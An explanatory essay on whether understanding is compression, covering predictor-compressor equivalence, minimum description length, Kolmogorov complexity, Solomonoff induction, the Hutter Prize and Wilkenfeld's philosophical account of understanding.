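# Does compression constitute understanding?

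## What it means to say that understanding is compression

To compress data is to encode it in fewer bits than a literal copy needs, while keeping it recoverable. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers think that understanding is closely related to compression, and some think the two are the same. On their view, to understand the motions of the planets is to have a short description from which one can work out where the planets were and will be. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, defended the view under the slogan "comprehension is compression" (comprehension and understanding are synonyms in this debate). Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, credit the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld with bringing the view into the philosophy of understanding in 2018, when he defined understanding as a kind of compression.

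The view matters more now than it did in 2002 because of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Their developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and training a system to predict is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress. So if understanding is compression, one can quickly conclude that language models understand what they read. Judging that argument takes a little information theory, some care with the word "understanding", and a precise statement of the view, which covers four different claims.

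### A better predictor is a better compressor

A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. A weather forecaster is a predictor, and so is a language model, which assigns a probability to every word that might follow the text so far. An outcome's code length under a predictor is the number of bits needed to encode it, which equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the outcome.

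$$L(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

An outcome with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs about 10.

Counting codewords explains the formula. There are only two binary strings of length 1, four of length 2 and eight of length 3, so any code can give short codewords to only a few outcomes. Probabilities are limited in a similar way. They must add up to 1, so at most two outcomes can have probability 1/2, and at most four can have probability 1/4. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a code whose lengths are $-\log_2 p$, rounded up to whole bits. Conversely, every code in which no codeword is the beginning of another has a distribution that matches its lengths.

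The rounding would be a nuisance for very likely outcomes, since nobody can send a seventh of a bit. Arithmetic coding, the standard technique, avoids this by turning the whole sequence into one number:

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, in proportion to the predictor's probabilities.
2. It keeps the piece that belongs to the symbol that actually occurred, and divides that piece according to the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol.
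3. It carries on to the end of the sequence. The interval that remains has a width equal to the product of all the probabilities along the way, and the encoder sends a short binary fraction that lies inside it.

Specifying a number in an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, so a wider final interval gives a shorter message. The decoder runs the same predictor, finds which piece of the interval contains the number, outputs that piece's symbol and repeats. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the procedure wastes only about one bit over the whole sequence if the arithmetic is precise enough.

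Prediction and compression are linked because, in arithmetic coding, a predictor that gives higher probability to what actually happens leaves a wider interval and therefore a shorter code. Developers train a language model by minimising log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average code length of the training text under the model.

A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If it needs $L$ bits for a sequence, we can treat $2^{-L}$ as the probability it assigns to that sequence. To predict the next symbol, we append each possible symbol in turn and measure how much longer the compressed file becomes. A symbol that adds 3 bits counts as eight times as likely as one that adds 6. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to generate new data.

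### Paying for the rule

Suppose someone has kept a record of 1,000 days, writing 1 for rain and 0 for dry. A literal copy takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose they find a rule that predicts each day correctly 90% of the time, and that writing down the rule, including the figure of 90%, takes 50 bits. (Fifty bits is about six typed characters, so the rule must be something very terse, like "same as yesterday" in a notation agreed beforehand.)

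With the rule in hand, each correct prediction costs $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.152$ bits and each miss costs $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32$ bits. The record contains 900 hits and 100 misses:

$$900 \times 0.152 + 100 \times 3.32 \approx 137 + 332 = 469 \text{ bits}$$

Adding the 50 bits for the rule gives a total of 519 bits, compared with 1,000 for the literal copy. The misses are a tenth of the record but take up about 70% of its code. Overestimating the rule's accuracy also makes the code longer. If the code had been designed for a rule that was right 99% of the time, but the rule was right only 90% of the time, the record would have taken about 677 bits instead of 469, not counting the rule itself.

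We add the 50 bits because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that gives exactly this record the codeword "1". The record then compresses to a single bit, but only because the codebook now contains it. With a code fixed in advance, almost nothing random compresses. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. A saving of 481 bits is therefore overwhelming evidence that the weather record has some regularity in it.

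The general form of this accounting is the two-part description: a model $M$, plus the data $D$ encoded with its help. Its total length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

and the model compresses the data when this total is less than $L(D)$, the length of the data without a model. In the example $L(M)$ is 50 and $L(D \mid M)$ is 469. The minimum description length principle, the subject of Grünwald's tutorial, tells a statistician to choose the model with the smallest total. This penalises models that fit too well. Given any $n$ points on a graph (no two directly above each other), there is a polynomial of degree $n-1$ that passes through all of them, but it has as many coefficients as there are points, and it typically does badly on new points from the same source. A simpler curve with some error usually gives the shorter total.

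Whether a rule compresses the data also depends on how much data there is. The weather rule takes 50 bits to state and saves about 0.53 bits a day, so it shortens the record only if the record covers at least 95 days. On a 60-day record, the same rule with the same accuracy would compress nothing.

The model's probabilities determine the length of the data given the model, but the length of the model depends on the notation used to write it down. This is a weakness, because the same hypothesis can be long in one notation and short in another, as Grünwald warns. For neural networks, one must also decide how precisely to write each parameter (a number that training adjusts). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that this choice shifts the trade-off between the length of the model and the length of the data given the model.

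### Kolmogorov complexity

Allowing every description that a computer could follow makes the notation less arbitrary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

Grünwald illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Coding it as the output of a biased coin takes about 0.72 bits per symbol, or roughly 7,200 bits in all. The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate as many of them as one likes, so their complexity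 is very low.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect on the length of the shortest program. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string (the invariance theorem). For short strings, this constant can outweigh everything else. A more serious problem is that no program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program for it. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore well defined but uncomputable, and a working compressor gives only an upper limit on it. The measure also leaves out running time, and Chaitin says explicitly that he does not care how long the smallest program takes to produce its output.

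### Compressing the data without having a small model

Reducing one term of $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$ does not necessarily reduce the other. Queloz and Beckmann call reducing $L(D \mid M)$ "data compression" and reducing $L(M)$ "model compression", and a system can be excellent at data compression while being enormous.

Language models are the obvious case. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file with several methods and reported the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with and without counting the size of the model. The two classical compressors could use the whole file, while the neural models read it in chunks of 2,048 bytes.

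| Compressor | Data only | Data plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small neural network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |

Llama 2, a language model from Meta, is by far the best predictor in the table. But it takes up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so the full two-part description is 14 times the size of the text. As with the weather rule, more data would help. If the 8.9% rate held, the total would be smaller than a literal copy after about 15 gigabytes of similar text.

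Prequential coding is a way to also avoid sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and train it in step as the data arrive, and the sender encodes each piece before it is used for training. The total message length is then the code length of the data plus the size of the training script, which is tiny. Delétang and colleagues note that this gives better compression for very large networks, but they did not use it, because both sides would have to repeat the training.

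"This model compresses text" could mean that the encoded text is short when the model's own size isn't counted, which is true of Llama 2. It could also mean that the encoded text and the model together are short, which depends on how much text there is and how the model's size is counted. Anyone who equates compression with understanding has to choose between these meanings.

### Three things people call understanding

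Like "compression," the word "understanding" has more than one meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes several, three of which matter here.

Understanding why something happened requires getting the cause right. If faulty wiring burned down a house, someone who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned down. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing the cause is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Duncan Pritchard's example of a person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull makes the tides rise and fall. Pritchard thinks this person knows why the tides move but will not understand why until they see how the cause produces the effect.

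Someone who understands football or algebraic geometry has what philosophers call objectual understanding, which is understanding of a subject matter. Stephen Grimm suggests that what they understand is a structure whose parts depend on one another. Objectual understanding comes in degrees, and knowing many truths about a subject does not seem to guarantee it. A pupil can learn many facts about geometry from a trusted teacher and still not understand geometry.

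Understanding a language is another kind of understanding. *Understanding a Communicated Thought*, by Carter, Gordon and Grodniewicz, gives the example of the sentence "Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture". The mathematician Terence Tao and a fourteen-year-old with no interest in mathematics both understand it as English speakers and would agree on what it states, but Tao understands far more about the fact it reports.

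It is easy to lose track of what a language model is supposed to understand. A model that has processed a medical textbook might understand English, medicine, or why a particular patient fell ill. A person could accept that compression amounts to understanding in one of these cases but not in the others.

### Four claims

"Understanding is compression" can mean any of the following.

- The identity claim: understanding a thing and compressing information about it are the same thing. One clear case of either without the other would refute it.
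- The sufficiency claim: whatever compresses data about a thing well enough thereby understands it. A system that compressed the data as well as anyone could ask and still did not understand the thing would refute it.
- The necessity claim: nothing understands a thing without compressing information about it. Someone who understood a thing while holding no description of it shorter than the raw facts would refute it.
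- The evidence claim: good compression is a sign of understanding but not what understanding consists in. It would fail as a claim about signs if better compressors turned out to understand no better than worse ones, on some independent test of understanding.

Identity implies both sufficiency and necessity. But someone could accept both and still deny identity, because two things can always occur together and still be distinct. Roughly the same animals have hearts and kidneys, for example, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. The sufficiency claim also needs a number, or at least a standard, for "well enough". Otherwise its defenders can answer every counterexample by saying that the system did not compress well enough.

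The three best-known objections all deny that compression is sufficient for understanding. The lookup-table objection uses the example of a stored list that pairs every possible input with its output and computes nothing. Such a list could give all the right answers, so right answers do not guarantee understanding. This objection is aimed at anyone who measures compression by predictive success alone. The grounding objection concerns systems that learn only from text. Such a system might exploit the relations among words very well while nothing connects those words to what they stand for. The third objection is that understanding requires explanation, and a rule can predict without explaining anything. It bears most directly on understanding why something is the case.

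If any of these objections succeeds, compression is not sufficient for understanding, so the two cannot be identical. Compression could still be necessary, because each objection describes a system that predicts or compresses without understanding, and a counterexample to necessity would have to show understanding without compression. The usual candidates are practical wisdom and craft skill, which people seem to have without being able to reduce them to rules. Compression can also be good evidence of understanding despite isolated counterexamples, since good evidence need not be infallible. But the lookup table weakens this claim somewhat if good answers are the only evidence of compression anyone has.

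## The case from algorithmic information theory

The most direct argument that comprehension is compression comes from one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, treats a scientific or mathematical theory as a computer program and the facts as its output. His argument has four steps:

1. A theory is a program that computes the facts, and its length in bits measures its complexity.
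2. Every finite set of facts has a theory about as long as the facts themselves, namely the program that contains them and prints them.
3. Random facts have such a theory just as orderly ones do, so a theory of that length explains nothing.
4. A theory therefore explains the facts only to the extent that it is shorter than they are.

The second step comes from Leibniz, who observed in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that any finite set of points fits some equation, but that for points chosen at random the equation will be extremely complex. The mathematician Hermann Weyl sharpened this in 1932, arguing that if a law may be as complex as you like, there is always a law, so calling data lawful means nothing. Weyl did not see how to measure the complexity of a law. Chaitin measures it by counting the bits in the program. In *The Limits of Reason*, a 2006 article for *Scientific American*,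 he adds that the simpler the theory, the better you understand.

Chaitin's four steps show that a theory no shorter than its data explains nothing, which is a version of the necessity claim. They don't show that every shorter program explains something, so they don't quite establish his conclusion. Gzip cuts English text to about a third of its size, partly by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, and it seems odd to call the result even a poor explanation of what the text is about. Chaitin could reply that gzip explains the text slightly, but then "explains" means very little.

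He anticipates the objection that people understood things before there were computers, and replies that they did but could not measure how well. This reply treats compression as a measure of understanding, but a good measure of something need not be the thing itself, just as the height of a column of mercury is a good measure of temperature but is not temperature.

### Most data have no theory

Short programs are scarce, which is why compressing something is an achievement. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The number of programs that are at least $k$ bits shorter than that is at most

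$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k} = 2^{n-k+1} - 1$$

and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the $n$-bit strings can be shortened by $k$ bits or more. For 10 bits that is fewer than one string in 512.

Someone who has shortened a long record has almost certainly found some order in it, but Chaitin showed that whether they have found all of it usually cannot be proved. He calls a program "elegant" if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. He proved that showing a particular $N$-bit program to be elegant takes a formal theory of about $N$ bits, where the size of a theory is the length of a program that lists all its theorems.

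The proof starts with a theory of $N$ bits that proves only truths. A search program lists the theorems until it reaches one stating that some program $P$, longer than the search program itself, is elegant, then runs $P$ and outputs whatever $P$ outputs. If it found such a theorem, a program shorter than $P$ would have the same output as $P$, so $P$ would not be elegant and the theory would have proved a falsehood. The theory therefore cannot prove that any program longer than the search program is elegant. The search program's length is $N$ bits plus a fixed amount for the searching instructions. There are infinitely many elegant programs, but such a theory can prove only finitely many of them elegant.

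This is awkward for anyone who thinks full understanding means having the shortest program, since people could then understand something fully without being able to show it. It matters much less if understanding comes in degrees, because a shorter program is still better than a longer one.

Chaitin draws a stronger conclusion from a number he calls omega, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually halts. A theory needs about $N$ bits to determine $N$ bits of omega, so the digits have no explanation simpler than themselves. He describes the facts about these digits as true for no reason, and concludes that mathematics contains infinitely many facts that nobody could comprehend. That seems right if comprehending means understanding *why* a given digit is 1, which is the kind of understanding his argument addresses. Readers can still understand *what* omega is, since Chaitin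 defines it in a sentence they can follow.

### From short programs to prediction and action

Chaitin's argument concerns known facts, while Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the theory, wanted to predict unseen ones. His predictor uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that print each candidate next and compares the totals.

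This works well whenever the data come from a process that a computer could simulate. Call the process $\mu$, let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it, and let $M(x)$ be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$. The process $\mu$ is itself part of the mixture, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

up to a constant factor. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about code lengths:

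$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

Solomonoff's predictor thus uses at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than someone who knew the true process from the start, and this bound is smaller for simpler processes. If the 50-bit weather rule and its 90% accuracy are all there is to know about the weather, the predictor uses at most about 50 extra bits, however long the record grows.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, from the Hutter Prize contest he funds, uses the digits of π to illustrate the link between compression and prediction, since only someone who recognises the digits can compress or continue them. To extend the idea to action, Hutter combined Solomonoff's weighting with a reward signal to define an ideal agent, AIXI. It chooses the actions with the highest expected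 reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, summarises the result as a proof that optimal behaviour means guessing that the shortest program consistent with past observations controls the environment. In the same section, he goes further and equates compression with general intelligence.

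AIXI is uncomputable. A version with a limit of $t$ on running time and $l$ bits on program length takes time proportional to $t \cdot 2^l$, and for programs of only 300 bits the factor $2^l$ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the result ties compression to intelligence at an ideal limit and does not rank real systems. It also defines intelligence as success at reaching goals, so applying it to understanding requires the further premise that whatever predicts and acts as well as possible understands. Critics of the sufficiency claim deny that premise.

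### Understanding as an event

People often experience understanding as something that happens at a particular moment, which a file size doesn't capture. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009) offers an account that does. His learner stores its history of observations and keeps trying to improve its compressor. Each time it succeeds, its reward is the number of bits by which the new compressor shortens the old history. In the weather example, discovering the rule shortens the record from 1,000 bits to 519, so the reward is 481 bits.

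The account explains why people find some things boring. Television static can't be compressed, so watching it brings no reward. A nursery rhyme the learner knows by heart is already compressed as far as it can be, so it brings no reward either. The learner seeks out data with regularities it could find but hasn't yet.

Compression progress is attractive as a theory of curiosity, and it also solves a problem with noise. The unpredictable part of the weather record takes the same number of bits to encode before and after the discovery, so it drops out of the difference. But the reward depends on the learner's starting point. Someone who already knew the rule gets no reward from the same record, yet understands it just as well. Compression progress is therefore a better candidate for explaining how someone comes to understand something than for explaining what understanding is.

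### Ideal compression and the Turing test

Mahoney applied the theory to language well before large language models existed. He argues that a machine with an ideal text compressor would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Let $P(s)$ be the probability that people would write the string $s$. An ideal compressor has to compute $P$, because the best code for $s$ takes $-\log_2 P(s)$ bits. A machine that can compute $P(s)$ for every string, dialogues included, can also compute the probability that a person would give answer $a$ to question $q$:

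$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

The machine then draws its answers from exactly the same distribution as a person's, so the judge has no basis for telling machine from person.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same $P$, and that the judge consistently uses it to assess messages. He points out that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people differ in how they talk, the judge has to tolerate some oddity, and a judge who misses unlikely answers is easier to fool.

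The argument is valid for an ideal compressor, but even a small excess in code length can make a model detectable in principle. Suppose a model uses 0.01 bits per character more than $P$ to encode human conversation, which adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 characters typed by the human. The excess code length equals the average evidence available to a judge who knows both distributions, so this judge would have 10 bits of evidence that the human had typed them, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Real judges are much less discerning, so a good but imperfect compressor could well pass in practice. Even so, it would need to compress conversation well, and a low code length on encyclopedia articles does not guarantee that.

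An obvious objection is that people understand text but are very bad at compressing it. Mahoney replies that compression has two parts. The hard part is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod", which people do effortlessly. The easy part is turning probabilities into codewords that a decoder can reverse, which requires reproducing every probability exactly. Computers do this easily, but no two people would assign all the same probabilities, and one person's would change from day to day. The reply seems right to the extent that it protects the claim that understanding requires compression from this simple counterexample. People may hold compact knowledge of language without being able to produce a compressed file.

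### The Hutter Prize

Hutter turned these ideas into a contest in 2006. Entrants compress a fixed extract from English Wikipedia, originally 100 million bytes and since 2020 a billion bytes (a file called enwik9). The decompressed copy must match the original exactly. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and the prize is proportional to the improvement, so a 3% improvement earns €15,000 from a nominal fund of €500,000. The score counts the size of the programs along with the archive, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text in a program.

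According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the winning program must also run in under 50 hours with less than 10 GB of memory. It can use only one processor core and no graphics processors, partly so that people with ordinary computers can compete. As of April 2026, the record on that page was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and won €7,950.

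The rationale for the Hutter Prize is an unusually definite version of the claim that compression is sufficient for understanding. The contest's question-and-answer page prints a passage about web markup languages with 12 words missing. A reader can guess three of them by matching patterns of letters and some more from English grammar, but one requires counting, and the last few require knowing about markup. Hutter concludes that a program that can reconstruct text as well as a human should count as having the same understanding. He also cites Claude Shannon's estimate, based on experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. At the lower figure, enwik9 would compress to 75 million bytes.

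Compressors are now approaching that number. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks them on the same file without the prize's limits on time and hardware, and by November 2026 the program cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 million bytes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. But the comparison with Shannon is loose, because his subjects guessed plain text made of 26 letters and a space, while about a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and markup, which a program can compress without knowing any English. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) says that nobody knows how the winning systems win. They might have learned syntax, meaning or just the formatting, and he suspects that some recent entries fit this one file too closely. A program that got under 75 million bytes by exploiting the markup would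 meet Hutter's standard without showing that it understood the text.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a 2026 essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, accepts the theory behind the prize but criticises its scale. It argues that counting the program's size in the score excludes every large model from a one-gigabyte contest. A model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. The essay argues that, as a result, the prize has had almost no visible influence on AI in 20 years, and the winners resemble feats of low-level programming. The 2026 entry *cmix-obias*, an indirect descendant of fx2-cmix, fits that description, since one of its main novelties is a set of 15 optimisations that speed it up by 76%. The essay proposes scoring models on how well they predict future edits to Wikipedia, which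 nobody can memorise in advance.

Hutter's partial answer is that entrants can use prequential coding, so that a large network need not be included in the archive. *tufazip* (He, 2026) did this with a 163-million-parameter Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and compressed the file to 105.39 million bytes. The run took two of Nvidia's data-centre processors about a week, so it would not qualify for the prize. Any pretrained parameters still counted toward the total. The run started from a small pretrained model, which added 4.33 million bytes but saved slightly more. A larger pretrained model reduced the encoded text to 99.17 million bytes, but its parameters took up so much space that the total was larger than with no pretraining.

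If the essay is right, a model can be very good at predicting new text and still have a poor total description length on a gigabyte of text. To measure a model's understanding, total description length would have to be computed over something like all the data the model has learned from, and no contest does that.

### Separating the rule from the noise

The theory has a more basic difficulty even with unlimited computing power, because the shortest description of noisy data mostly describes the noise. Of the 519 bits in the compressed weather record, about 50 express the rule and 469 record which days it got right and wrong, given its accuracy. On a record ten times as long, the rule would make up about 1% of the description, although nobody would understand the weather any less. A record of 1,000 coin tosses contains nothing to understand, yet its shortest description is longer than that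 of the weather record.

Hutter replies on his page that noise adds the same amount to every contestant's total, so the differences between totals still reflect regularities. He adds that people can be too quick to decide what is noise. For example, a typist who confuses y and z may be using a German keyboard, and a compressor that links such typos to the topic of the article has found a real regularity. Both points are fair, and the first is enough for ranking two compressors, but it doesn't identify which part of a description expresses understanding.

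Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this in the 1970s. Describe a string in two stages: first describe a set of strings that contains it, then say which member of the set it is. Picking one member out of a set $S$ takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest number of bits needed for the second stage when the first stage may use at most $\alpha$ bits:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min \{ \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha \}$$

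Here are four sets that contain the weather record, on the assumption that it has no regularity beyond the 50-bit rule.

| Set | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 1,000 days | a few | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Records on which the rule fails exactly 100 times | 50 | 464 | 514 |
| The same set, cut down with 200 further bits about this record | 250 | 264 | 514 |
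| This record alone | 514 | 0 | 514 |

(The total is 5 bits below the earlier 519 because the set fixes the exact number of failures, which a 90% probability does not.)

The first 50 bits of description save 536 bits in the second stage. After that, each extra bit saves only one, as it would when spelling out noise. The last three rows have the same total, so the total doesn't distinguish a statement of the rule from a literal copy of the record in its shortest form. The second row stands out because it reaches this minimum with the simplest set. The regularity in the record is the 50 bits it takes to describe that set.

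Moshe Koppel's "sophistication", from the late 1980s, does the same with programs. Many pairs of program and input print a given string. Among the pairs whose combined length is close to the minimum, the length of the shortest program is the string's sophistication. The program must halt on every input, because otherwise the universal computer itself could be the program, with the whole compressed string as its input, and every string would have the same trivial sophistication. Coin tosses have a sophistication near zero, since the program only has to print its input, and the weather record has a sophistication of about 50 bits.

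This improves on plain Kolmogorov complexity, and anyone who defends the identity claim should probably mean something like it. But it is still uncomputable, and its value depends on what counts as "close to the minimum". If a cruder 20-bit rule gave a total only 6 bits longer, the record's sophistication would be 50 bits with a tolerance of 5 bits and 20 bits with a tolerance of 10.

The mathematician Nikolai Vereshchagin criticised the definition because, for strings with high sophistication, the simplest adequate set can encode facts about which short programs halt. Those facts are the same for every string and have nothing to do with the subject of any particular one. He proposed stricter definitions, allowing only sets that are easy to compute from the string.

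Even if the mathematics were repaired, separating regularity from noise would not separate the regularities of the thing described (its domain structure) from those of the notation. In a Wikipedia file, the rule that every opening tag has a closing tag is as regular as anything in the article on gravity, so a high sophistication for the file would not answer Fraser's question.

### Which computer, and who can find the program

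All these quantities depend on the choice of universal computer. Anyone can design a computer on which the complete text of Wikipedia has a one-bit program, by building the text in. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Mahoney explains that it holds because a program in one language becomes a program in another if you attach a compiler, which adds a length that doesn't grow with the data. For the rigged computer, however, the compiler has to contain Wikipedia, so the theorem gives no useful bound until the data are much larger than Wikipedia. The better, practical reply is to fix the computer before looking at the data, as the Hutter Prize does by requiring ordinary Windows or Linux programs.

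In description and prediction, enough data eventually outweigh any initial bias from the choice of universal computer, but this isn't true in general for action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed universal computers on which Hutter's agent AIXI behaves terribly forever. The weighting makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to permanent disaster, so it never departs and never gathers the data that would correct this belief. The theorem linking compression to intelligent behaviour holds relative to a weighting, so its significance depends heavily on choosing a sensible one, and the theory doesn't specify which weightings are sensible.

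Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Mahoney's proof of this is close to Chaitin's. If a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits and print it, which contradicts the string's complexity. Uncomputability is less of a problem than it looks, because the upper limit that a working compressor gives is enough to show that data have structure. But nobody can show in general that data lack structure. Mahoney imagines a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". That description fits in a line, yet without the key the file looks like noise, and compressing it would mean guessing the key or breaking the cipher. A short description that nobody can find gives nobody any understanding, so a defender of the view that compression constitutes understanding has to mean descriptions that somebody or something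 actually has.

Even having the shortest program for some data may not be enough to understand it. Hutter speculates on his page that if the universe runs on simple computable laws, the shortest program for enwik9 might be only a few kilobytes long. It would simulate the universe from the beginning, find Wikipedia, and print it. But to learn from this program what Wikipedia says about the tides, one would have to simulate the history of the universe up to the twenty-first century. A natural objection is that a description no one can use in a reasonable time is not comprehension. Chaitin counts only the length of a program, so he can't make that objection without adding a condition on running time.

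## Two philosophical accounts of understanding and compression

Philosophers of science had an idea much like Chaitin's, but they counted laws instead of bits. Their view, unificationism, is that we understand the world better when we can derive more of it from fewer assumptions. Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) starts with the ordinary explanation that water turns to steam because heat speeds up its molecules until they escape the forces between them. This explains one general pattern by relating it to another, and Friedman asks why that gives us any understanding.

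Friedman argued that we can have good reason to expect steam without understanding why it forms, just as a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without helping us understand why it came. Familiarity doesn't explain understanding either. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but few understand them, and physics often explains familiar things, like the bending of light, by unfamiliar ones, like electromagnetic waves. Friedman also denied that we must already understand whatever does the explaining, since the behaviour of fundamental particles may be a brute fact and still explain other things.

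Friedman's own answer was that a law explains other laws by unifying them, which means reducing the number of laws we have to accept independently. If we only counted statements, we could join a law about falling bodies to a law about gases with an "and", and one law would entail two, but nobody would understand falling bodies or gases any better. Counting bits avoids this problem without a special condition, because the joined law is about as long as its two parts together. Friedman's condition of independence has been harder to defend. The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised the theory, and *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) offers a repair that meets his objection but also raises serious problems for the notion of independent acceptability.

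In Kitcher's 1981 version, we understand by deriving many conclusions with the same few patterns of argument. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert argued in 1994 that a person understands a phenomenon by fitting it into what they already believe, in a way that makes the whole more unified. The same explanation could therefore help one person but not another.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, accepts the central insight of unificationism, which he sums up as "more cognitive bang for less cognitive buck". By his definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation and a process that together generate more useful information about the object from an accurate, shorter description.

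The definition is comparative because he thinks "she understands" is shorthand for "she understands well enough for the purpose at hand." His six-year-old daughter understands why he was late from work, because he told her that a meeting ran long. His spouse has been stuck in meetings herself and can work out what probably made this one run long and how he felt about it, so she understands his lateness better than the daughter does.

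Context sets the standard for understanding. Wilkenfeld understands first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") by the standards of his students, but perhaps not if he were competing with the great logician Alfred Tarski for a job. Context also determines which kind of information is useful. Being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't normally count toward understanding logic. The person must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Otherwise, someone who produced many facts without knowing which ones matter could count as understanding better.

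The object can be almost anything, including an event, a person, a painting or a theory. But he sets languages aside as a possible special case, so his account doesn't directly cover what it takes to understand English.

The representation is a compact kernel, and the process is whatever unpacks it. Hardly anyone remembers the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who remembers how the sequence starts and that each later number is the sum of the two before it can regenerate them by adding. This account uses Grünwald's two-part description to measure length.

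He holds the accuracy clause least firmly. Some philosophers think people understood combustion through the false theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and he says anyone who agrees can drop the clause. He still needs some limit on falsehood, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who remembered a single contradiction could derive every truth on every subject. The definition doesn't restrict how the person acquired the representation, so one acquired by luck would count.

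### The student who memorised a proof

Wilkenfeld's main evidence is a true story from graduate school. To save time in an exam, a fellow student memorised an entire soundness proof, which shows that a system of logical rules never leads from truths to a falsehood. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers only that the proof uses induction to show that each rule preserves truth, and works out the rest. Both can write down the same proof, but only the logician seems to understand it.

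The story is good evidence that reproducing something isn't enough for understanding it. It is less clear that the student failed to understand the proof because he lacked compression, since he also lacked useful knowledge of logic. Wilkenfeld replies that someone who understands can go beyond what they have stored, and once we care about that, the ratio of stored to producible information matters. His earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), explained understanding as having a representation that one can mentally manipulate in useful ways. He now thinks a logician could understand the proof without being able to adapt it to other systems, as long as she has it in compressed form.

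The logician needs to remember very little about this proof because she has years of training in how proofs work, but the definition doesn't specify whether that training, as part of the process, counts towards the length. If it doesn't, a person could put the whole proof in the process, just as a codebook can store a whole weather record under the codeword "1". If it does, the logician's total is probably much longer than the student's, since a mathematical education takes up more room than one proof. The logician then has the shorter total only when the data include many proofs. That seems right, but it means we can't use a compression account to judge someone's understanding of a single proof without looking at what else they can do.

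Wilkenfeld's account might also seem to imply that people with excellent memories understand less, because they have less need to compress. He answers that someone can store the same information both in full and in compressed form. He has memorized the multiplication table up to 12, but he could also rebuild it by repeated addition, and he understands multiplication because of this second ability.

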